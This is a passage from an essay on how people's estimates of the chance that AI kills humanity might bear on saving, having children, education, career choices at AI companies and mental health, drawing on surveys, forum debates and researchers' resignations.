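Giving everything at once also has a drawback, because donors learn more over time about which projects work. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* suggests a compromise. A donor who knew that donations would stop mattering in five years could give 20% of their wealth each year, and one who had ten years could give 10%. Someone who thinks both are equally likely could start with the average, 15%. Spreading gifts evenly is a rule of thumb for people who can't tell whether early or late gifts do more good.

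### Whether frightened people save less

Economists have looked for the effects of fear in surveys and national statistics. The closest precedent is nuclear war. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, found that Americans had saved less in periods when the threat seemed greater. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, attributed this to people expecting shorter lives. He found large effects with several measures of the threat, but did not consider the tests conclusive. The data covered only a few decades, and changes in taxes, inflation and pensions during that time could also have affected saving.

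Slemrod then compared 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984 in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, using Gallup surveys that asked people how likely they thought a world war was. Where the share who thought war likely was 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, after allowing for other influences on saving.

That effect is too large to take literally. If only the extra 10% of people changed their behavior, they would have had to reduce their saving by an average of 41% of income, more than almost anyone saves. Perhaps people in those countries who didn't call war likely were also more afraid of it than people elsewhere. But 20 countries are very few for such a comparison, and people in the countries with more fear of war may have saved less for reasons the study didn't measure.

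For *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod surveyed individuals by telephone in April and October 1990, which avoided some of these problems. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after they accounted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, but it can't show that fear caused the difference, because someone with a generally bleak outlook might both expect a war and see little point in saving.

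The Cold War also shows the financial cost of preparing for a disaster that doesn't come. A 30-year-old who stopped saving in 1982 for fear of nuclear war would now be 74 and need money for old age, even though the fear may have been reasonable at the time.

Research on death from ordinary causes makes it more plausible that beliefs about survival affect saving. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) found that young people underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate theirs. In a standard model of saving over a lifetime, these mistaken beliefs led the young to save 26% less than they would have with accurate beliefs, and retired people to spend their savings 27% more slowly. The model matched real spending much better with these beliefs than with life tables. The survey respondents' own saving was also related to their mistaken beliefs in the way the model predicts.

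An earlier version of Heimer and colleagues' paper gives the example of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4% chance of living another five years but believes the chance is 92.8%. His mistake adds about 1.4 percentage points to his estimate of his yearly risk of death, more than the 1.05 points that Hubinger's 10% adds. So a young man who knew his true risk from other causes and accepted Hubinger's 10% would still expect to live longer than this man does. Many young people may already be saving as if they faced a danger of that size, without having thought about AI. But some of the pessimism, as in other surveys about death, may come from people who answer 50% when they are unsure.

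The best recent data on AI and saving are about fear of unemployment. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added questions to a national survey of about 1,300 American household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. The bank's *Worker survey* reports that the share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%, and the share who expected to save less of their pay over the next year rose from 11% to 21%.

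In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) found that workers worried about AI were more likely to expect their saving rate to fall. Standard theory predicts instead that people who fear for their jobs will save more as a precaution. Money problems may explain much of this difference, since someone who is short of money may see the need for a larger reserve but be unable to build one. Among people who could afford less than the year before, those worried about AI were twice as likely as the rest to expect to save less.

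The share of workers expecting to save less rose by ten percentage points between the two years, while the share worried about AI rose by about five. Even if every newly worried worker had switched to expecting lower savings because of AI, that would explain only about half of the increase. The survey also recorded how much people expected to save, which may differ from what they actually saved, and it did not ask whether they thought AI might kill them.

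## Having children

Putting off having a child because of the danger from AI is harder to undo than stopping pension payments, which a person can restart a few years later. Someone who waits for the danger to pass may by then be too old to have a child.

Prospective parents who take the danger seriously face several separate questions: whether having a child is fair to the child, whether it would make their own lives better, whether it would take time they need for something else, and whether to wait. The probability matters a lot for some of these questions and hardly at all for others.

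*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, asks leading figures in AI whether they would have a child today. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Movie Review* that many of those who fear AI will kill everyone say no, while nearly all the optimists call this the best time in history to have one. Dario Amodei, who has given a 25% chance of things going very badly, says people should do what they would have done anyway. Lee reports for DigitalToday that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, calls it "a really good time to have children". Fortune reports that Yudkowsky advises against bringing any more children into the world, but Mowshowitz says the worried interviewees don't try to dissuade anyone else.

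### A child's chance of growing up

If AI has a steady 1% chance of killing a child each year, close to Hubinger's 10% over a decade, a baby born now has about an 83% chance of surviving to age 18 (0.99^18). The table repeats this calculation for other annual levels of AI risk and gives the average number of years the child would live before turning 18. It leaves out other causes of death, which kill only about 1% of American children by that age.

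| Yearly chance that AI kills the child | Chance of escaping it to age 18 | Average years lived before 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 17.8 |
| 1% | 83% | 16.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 11.8 |
| 10% | 15% | 8.1 |

The 83% figure assumes the same risk every year, although a child's chances may depend mostly on whether superintelligence arrives during their childhood. It also covers only the years up to age 18. At the same annual risk, the child would have a 55% chance of not being killed by AI before age 60. Neither figure describes the life of a surviving child, who might grow up under AI rule, lose both parents in a smaller catastrophe, or live for centuries.

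### Whether it is fair to the child

Julia Wise (2024), in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, compares the worry about having children in the face of AI risk with the fear of nuclear war in the 1980s, when a friend's parents asked their priest whether it was acceptable to have a child. The priest said yes. Wise, a mother of three, thinks a reasonably happy life that ends early is better for the person than never being born. She isn't sure about babies, but thinks most children are having a good time by about the age of one, so even another 5 or 10 years would be very worthwhile for hers. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

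If Wise is right, the probability of doom has almost no bearing on fairness to the child. If each year is good for the child, a life of eight years is still good, though eighty would be better, so none of the hazards in the table would make the life bad. The quality of the years and the way they end matter more. A slow collapse with hunger and violence, unlike a sudden death, could make a child's last years miserable.

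One objection is that having a child you expect to die early is different from having a child who dies early unexpectedly. A reader of Nikola Jurkovic's *Mourning a life without AI* (2025), a post about giving up the hope of a family, argued that nobody would choose to have a child they knew would die of cancer at ten, and that a child who learned their parents had never expected them to learn to drive or have a first kiss would feel like the victim of a cruel joke. The reader is an antinatalist, someone who thinks it is wrong to create any human life, but people who aren't antinatalists can also accept the objection.

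Another reader answered that he would still have wanted his parents to have him even if they had known he would die at ten. He added that in an extinction the child would die at about the same time as every other child, so they wouldn't miss out on what their friends had. A more general reply is what philosophers call the non-identity problem. For this child, the only alternative to a shorter life in a more dangerous world was not to exist, so it is hard to say the parents have harmed the child, provided the child's life is worth living. It doesn't follow that the parents ought to have a child, since few people think there is a duty to create happy lives.

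The objection also depends on how high the estimate is, unlike Wise's argument. A parent who accepts Hubinger's 10% expects the child to outlive the decade, and is no more planning an early death for the child than a parent with a family history of heart disease is. The objection is much stronger for someone who puts the risk at 90%.

People who defend having children often point out that about half of all children used to die before the age of 15. If a 50% risk were reason enough not to have a child, nobody should have had one until industrial times. The antinatalist reader replied that parents in the past still assumed their children would grow up and have children of their own. Most couples had several children, so at least one was likely to grow up. With six children who each have an independent 50% chance, the probability is 98%. With a 50% risk of extinction, all six live or all six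 die, so the probability that any survives is only 50%.

Each child's own prospects are the same in both cases, so the difference doesn't affect fairness to the child, but it does matter to parents who want someone to outlive them. The historical comparison is also weaker than it looks because couples had little reliable contraception and often needed their children's labor. The fact that they had children doesn't show that they had weighed the risk and found it acceptable.

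Wise says her argument assumes that the worst outcome is death. If AI could keep people alive in lasting misery, a longer life might be worse for the child, and she advises anyone undecided to think about this more than she has. Several of Jurkovic's readers raised the same fear. One said he would refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of a thousand years of torture, however likely a utopia was. Another thought that if people manage to make AI care about humans at all, they can probably make it care in a good way. The probability of such miserable futures matters a great deal here, but most estimates of P(doom) either leave them out or combine them with extinction.

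### What the parents can expect

Jurkovic thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years. He had hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one and now expects he won't. If the risk were the same every year, his estimate would give a child born now at most about a 54% chance of surviving it to age 18.

Jurkovic's best-known critic in the replies thought he had a better than 90% chance of raising a family in a fairly normal way if he tried. She gave superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 5% chance of killing everyone within a century of being built. Together these give 0.05%, a thousandth of his estimate. Another reader suspected that ordinary accidents were a greater danger to a family than that. The critic said her main point would hold for anyone whose P(doom) was high but below 50%, because they could still expect to raise a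 child to adulthood. She added that even Jurkovic had some chance of doing so, which she took to be 15%. That figure seems to come from his example of a button with a 60% chance of killing him and a 15% chance of sending him to a utopia, though he would survive pressing it 40% of the time.

Jurkovic also has a reason that doesn't depend on anyone dying. He expects that if people survive, the world will become unrecognizable, and he doesn't want to raise simulated children in an imitation of the old one. He wouldn't be interested in simulated children without feelings, and he thinks it would be wrong to give ones with feelings worse lives than they could have had in the real world. The critic replied that he really meant he didn't *want* a family because of AGI. Parents have always raised children for a world unlike their own. Another reader asked why he couldn't raise real children in the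 utopia, since they would probably adapt to it more easily than he would. The post contains no convincing answer.

In an earlier LessWrong discussion about whether there is still time to have children, a man who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about four years said he was having a child that year. He counted himself among the most pessimistic forecasters. He strongly rejected the idea that a happy childhood depends on hope for the future, arguing that young children enjoy what is happening now. But he accepted that someone who thinks disaster is probably two years away has a good reason not to have a child, because pregnancy and the first years are hard on parents and many of the rewards come later.

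How high does the risk have to be for this to matter? Suppose each of the first three years costs the parents twice as much happiness as each later year adds. If x is the chance of getting through the first three years, and the good years would otherwise continue for decades, the expected costs and benefits are equal when

2 × (1 − x) = x, or x = 2/3

That corresponds to a hazard of about 12.6% a year, or a 74% chance of doom within ten years. Jurkovic's 50% over 20 years is about 3.4% a year. The values are invented, but they suggest that the early effort is a good reason not to have children only for people who expect disaster very soon.

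The calculation leaves out dread. One of Jurkovic's readers thought he would hate feeling unable to protect a baby from a hostile superintelligence. Parents describe the same helplessness in Shammas (2026), *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report published three weeks after Coxon's resignation. According to *Майките срещу AI*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian version of the report, Liz Black, a writer with a three-year-old son, feels the danger as a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind and tries to concentrate on her son instead. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who is quoted in the same article, has no children, partly because he worries about people losing control of AI. How much a parent suffers from such thoughts probably depends at least as much on temperament as on the estimate.

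### Children and work on AI safety

Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the risk in Carlsmith's argument at 65%, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he didn't have a second child because he had come to expect very powerful AI sooner. His probability that it would arrive by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%, and he said he now expected it even sooner. He didn't think there was a clear answer for everyone.

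Others in the discussion asked whether having a child would interfere with work on reducing the danger. The answer depends more on how much one person can change the risk than on how high it is. Someone who is certain of doom and can do nothing about it gives up no useful work by having a child, while a researcher who puts the risk at only 5% might have a lot to contribute. Wise accepts that people may put the work first or arrange their family life as they like, even if the work suffers. She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, especially in the case of mothers, and suggests paying for a lot of childcare. But she thinks that treating childlessness as proof of dedication would damage the field.

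### Whether to wait

Some of the worried people in *The AI Doc* want to deal with AI before deciding whether to have children. One of Jurkovic's readers was looking forward to becoming a parent once AI had made the world safe.

Leaving aside ordinary deaths and infertility, waiting for the danger to pass doesn't change a couple's chance of ending up with a grown child. Suppose they accept Hubinger's 10%, expect all the danger to fall within the next ten years, and could have a child either now or at the end of that time. A child born now has a 90% chance of outliving the danger, and if the couple wait, they have the same chance of being alive to have one. The two chances would also be equal if the risk were 1% or 60%. Waiting only prevents cases where a child lives for a few years and then dies with everyone else. People who think it wrong to start such a life have a reason to prevent this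 for the child's sake, but people who agree with Wise do not.

The risk of infertility makes waiting worse. If the couple have a 30% chance of being unable to conceive in ten years, their chance of having a grown child falls from 90% to 63%. Even if they remain fertile, a ten-year wait lowers that chance from 83% to 75% under a constant 1% annual hazard that never ends.

A short wait makes more sense for a 25-year-old who expects to learn a lot about the danger in the next two or three years than for someone nearing 40, who has much less time. Those who wait also stand to lose more if they are wrong. If AI goes very well, medicine might let people have children later in life, but if AI turns out not to matter much, those who waited may have missed their chance. One person in the LessWrong discussion asked the would-be parent to imagine how that would feel. Another recommended having children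 sooner, because rapid change may demand a lot of parents' attention and older children need less of it.

### Whether fear changes how many children people have

There is little evidence on whether fear of AI affects births. Shammas's report describes parents who feel guilty or frightened, but most of them already had children when they became worried. Birth records can't yet show any effect of the alarm in September 2026, since a child conceived on the day Coxon resigned would be due around June 2027.

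Recent surveys about family size mostly ask about money or the state of the world in general. The United Nations Population Fund surveyed 14,000 adults for a 2025 report and found that one in five expected to have fewer children than they wanted. Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults* (2026) lists the cost, insecure work and fear of the future as obstacles. In the American Family Survey of 3,000 people in August 2025, respondents named finances twice as often as any other reason for limiting family size, according to The Independent. In April 2026, a Harris Poll asked 629 Americans aged 18 to 45 who didn't want more children, or weren't sure, to weigh financial concerns against the state of the world. The Miami Herald reports that 44% blamed both equally. Fear of AI could be part of "the state of the world", but these answers don't show how large a part.

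*AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that young people put off having families because AI makes their incomes unpredictable. That is plausible given how often people cite money as a reason, but the same anxiety would deter someone whose P(doom) was zero.

Climate change has received more study. A 2024 survey in *The Lancet Planetary Health* found that 52% of 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 were hesitant to have children because of it (hrnews1, *52% of Young Americans Say Climate Change Makes Them Hesitant*). But hesitation at that age is weak evidence of what people will do later. The Pew Research Center asked 770 adults under 50 why they were unlikely ever to have children. The most common major reason was that they just didn't want to (57%), while 38% cited the state of the world apart from the environment. Cohen (2026) reanalyzed the Pew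 data in *Most Americans who aren’t having children don’t want to* and also found that personal preference dominated. Some people may cite a global threat to explain a decision they would have made anyway.

The Cold War studies of fear and saving did not measure births, and national birth rates offer only a rough check on whether fear reduced them. American fertility reached its postwar peak of about 3.7 children per woman in 1957, the year the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile. Fear may still have reduced births, since prosperity and earlier marriage could easily have hidden its effect. For AI, researchers could run a better test by asking people to estimate their own risk of dying from it, how much they fear losing work and how many children they plan to have, then counting their children years later, much as the Health and Retirement Study followed its respondents to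 see who died.

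## Choosing and leaving jobs

Some people who believe AI may kill them spend their careers trying to prevent it. This makes little sense if they care only about their own survival, because one person's work barely changes the danger.

### What one career can change

Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. On average, each of them raises everyone's chance of survival, including their own, by one in a million. For someone with 40 years left, a full career of about 80,000 hours adds about 21 minutes to their life expectancy. The 2023 lifetime simulation includes a guess that healthy living and avoiding dangerous activities could raise a person's chance of living to see AGI by about one percentage point, which is 10,000 times the increase in survival from one person's safety career.

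But a one-in-a-million reduction also saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, because about 8 billion people are alive. Over a full career, that is one life for every ten hours of work. The case for the work therefore rests almost entirely on the benefit to other people, but it doesn't require extreme altruism. Someone who values a stranger's life at a thousandth of their own would still value 8,000 lives at eight times their own.

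A person's estimate of the danger matters more to this altruistic case than to the selfish one. A career that removes one part in 100,000 of the risk saves 8,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 10%, and 800 if it is 1%. The selfish benefit is tiny at either estimate. All these figures are guesses, and they assume that the work helps. Research that made AI systems safer but also sped up their development could add to the danger.

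### Long training and short horizons

Alice Blair started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left the following year. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", she told Forbes, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She now writes for the Center for AI Safety and doesn't plan to return. *No Fate But What We Make*, on elmerdata.ai, recounts that Adam Kaufman left Harvard, where he was studying physics and computer science, to work on deceptive AI behavior at Redwood Research. Forbes published these stories in August 2025. They cover only a few named students, so they can't establish how common such decisions are.

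Blair had about three years of her degree left. A 10% risk of death from AI over ten years, spread evenly, would have given her a 97% chance of surviving those three years, and a 50% risk would have given her an 81% chance. Fear of dying before graduation is therefore a strong reason to leave only for someone who estimates a very high risk or expects the danger almost immediately.

Nikola Jurkovic, who had given up hope of raising a family, made an argument that could hold even if AI never killed anyone. He said that if AI is going to automate a person's career by the end of the decade, each year in college takes a year away from a short career (Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*).

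The table compares three kinds of training with starting work immediately. The columns give the chance that AI ends the person's career within ten years, either by killing them or by taking over their work. The same yearly risk continues after that. The person has 40 years until retirement, values every working year equally and pays no training fees.

| Training | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
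| One year, which makes later work 20% more valuable | +17% | +16% | +11% | −5% |
| Three years, 50% more valuable | +39% | +36% | +20% | −25% |
| Eight years, twice as valuable | +59% | +53% | +9% | −68% |

A 10% risk hardly changes the result. The eight-year course is no longer worthwhile once the ten-year risk exceeds about 56%. The threshold is about 74% for the three-year course and 84% for the one-year course. The benefits of training in the table are invented, and readers can substitute their own, but few people who accept Hubinger's figure have reason to abandon a useful degree because of the risk of death.

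The calculation is different for someone who wants to reduce the danger, because their work has to come before the catastrophe. *Planning 80,000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, by a first-year university student, compares rushing into AI safety research with spending longer on training. If powerful AI comes soon, rushing achieves 5 units of good and training achieves nothing. If it comes later, rushing achieves 2 and training achieves 50. When p is the chance that it comes soon, rushing is better if

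5p + 2(1 − p) > 50(1 − p), or p > 91%

The student concludes that people should bet on the future in which they can do the most, even if it isn't the most likely one. This is sound, but the 91% threshold depends heavily on the made-up assumption that training would achieve 50 units. If it achieved only 10, the threshold would fall to 62%. One reader objected that the student treated career choice too much as an optimization problem, since the people the reader had seen do memorable work were drawn to their fields.

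In a podcast recorded in May 2026 and transcribed in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd 谈论为什么我们需要更新职业规划建议*, Benjamin Todd, who cofounded the career advice nonprofit, suggests that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore thinks young people should usually plan for AI arriving somewhat later than the shortest forecasts, while established people have less to gain from waiting and can concentrate on the next few years. He doesn't think most people should act as though nothing beyond three years matters.

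*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* advises against matching a career to the median forecast for AGI, because the forecasts are so uncertain and finding a path that suits you can easily matter more. A student can also leave a doctorate partway through if the outlook changes, which is easier than getting into one late.

### Staying at an AI company or leaving

Joseph Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He believed the technology such companies were building had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he also wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

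He joined Anthropic because he thought it might be where he could help most. He expected the company to do more good than harm, for instance by sharing evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation, and he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. He acknowledged that this comparison has to include what its employees would otherwise be doing. He also thought that working there could be right for someone whose own work did enough good, even if the company did more harm than good.

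Carlsmith also listed what might make him leave. The most likely reason was finding that he could do better work elsewhere, and another was being unable to write publicly as much as he wanted. One reader thought the post made a complete case for refusing the job and wanted him to campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith gave the objections less weight.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, after moving there from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He found the company's safety efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down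 because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "is trying its best" but is not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger can more easily believe that his presence helps, because his work is meant to make models safer, whereas Coxon's work on pretraining made them more capable.

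But safety researchers leave too. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation a week after Coxon. Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits* reports that he feared "permanent disempowerment or death of humanity", but thought the outcome was still open and wanted companies to coordinate and slow down. He gave no percentage in the quoted remarks.

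Suppose two safety researchers at the same company both put the risk at 10%. One thinks her research lowers it by three in a million, and that her help in making the company faster and more respectable raises it by one in a million. She therefore expects staying to save about 16,000 lives. The other reverses the two figures, so he expects staying to cause about 16,000 deaths. They can make opposite choices despite agreeing about the danger, because the 10% doesn't appear in either calculation.

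If the company would soon hire someone equally good, staying or leaving has little direct effect, and what the employee says in public may matter more. Coxon's departure drew enormous attention to his warning, but Hubinger's reply became news largely because he still worked there.

Employees also have reasons to misjudge their own influence. Samuel Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, told readers that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An employee can excuse almost any job by saying that someone worse would take it. In September 2026, Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that might value it at nearly $2 trillion, so its staff could have a large financial interest in concluding that staying helps. As a precaution, Carlsmith kept his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably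 leave or see his shares lose value. He also partly decided in advance what evidence would make him leave, which is another sensible protection.

### How much of a life to rearrange

One forum writer, who contributes indirectly to AI safety, argues that the danger from advanced AI shouldn't change most people's life plans very much, because prophecies have a long record of failure and technology is hard to forecast. The writer starts with an estimate of 10% for this century and lowers it to about 2%, out of a habit of dividing such forecasts by at least five. Two percent is not much more than an American's lifetime chance of dying from an opioid overdose, which the writer puts at 1.5%, and few people plan their lives around that risk.

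Dividing by five is hard to justify. The writer's own examples of bad forecasting include people who failed to foresee the industrial revolution or the importance of the internet, which suggests that forecasts can err in both directions. One reader also pointed out that the writer mostly argues that the risk is low, although the title had led the reader to expect an argument that even a high risk needn't change much.

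A better argument for caution is how much someone could lose by being wrong. Someone who accepts a 10% risk of being killed by AI over the next decade has, on that estimate, a 90% chance of not being killed by it and having to live without the degree, friendships or savings they gave up.

Anna Salamon gave similar advice in 2022 without assuming that the risk is small. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, she writes that skipping sleep may help with a problem that must be solved in five hours, but not with one that will take a year. It also matters whether people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home without the next mortgage payment may be right to work exhausting hours at a dull job, because they know the money will solve the problem.

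She thought AI met neither condition for dropping normal life. The most dangerous period might be two years away or more than thirty, and nobody reliably knew what would make AI safe. She therefore expected people to help more by building general abilities and keeping their friendships, hobbies and health. She had seen people burn themselves out on machine learning internships that she doubted were worth it. She also opposed putting off love and children, though she said this was probably her hardest opinion to justify. AI has advanced a great deal since 2022, which makes the long horizon less likely, but her argument rested more on not knowing what would make AI safe than on the date.

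Readers can test their plans by asking what they would do if their ten-year risk of death from AI were 1%, 10% or 50%, and what they would do if AI took their job but left them alive. Anything they would do in all four cases is safe to start now. For many people, that will include finishing a nearly complete degree, learning skills that are useful in several fields, and looking after their health. It also includes a job in AI safety if they would enjoy it and it would leave them employable elsewhere. If a step makes sense only at 50%, it is better to choose a reversible version, such as taking a year's leave from university instead of withdrawing.

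Emergency preparations can pass the same test. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* recommends steps that are cheap, broadly useful and don't require predicting exactly what will happen. Its author would spend perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on them, then go back to helping prevent the disaster.

### Living with the number

There is little direct evidence on how estimates of death from AI affect mental health. Research on climate change offers a rough comparison. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021). They found that 59% were very or extremely worried, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. The survey can't show how much of the harm came from the worry, since people who are already anxious or depressed may worry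 more about everything.

The evidence for AI is mostly opinion. Several readers of the 2022 comparison of causes of death said it made them uneasy. One was more worried that some young people he had met in effective altruism would die in the next decade from suicide or risky activities than from a global catastrophe. He suspected a link between poor mental health and a strong focus on such catastrophes, but called this only an intuition. Another feared that dwelling on their own deaths would make people less imaginative and lead them to choose worse careers. The comparison's author shared the concern about mental health and said it was the main reason for hesitating to publish.

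Acting on the worry may relieve some of it. Todd told Zershaaneh Qureshi that he feels a bit less stressed once he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best. That is one man's experience, and the same sense of duty could exhaust someone who never feels they have done enough. Todd also suggests donating and correcting misconceptions about AI, which don't require a new career.

Salamon thinks an encounter with danger can help people drop empty obligations and find courage, and that those people usually keep exercising, studying and seeing friends. Her essay offers a useful warning sign: people in trouble tend to live on stimulants and say they have no time for these activities. Anyone who can't sleep or work because of thoughts about death from AI, or who is thinking about suicide, needs help from a doctor or a crisis line now, whatever the true probability is.
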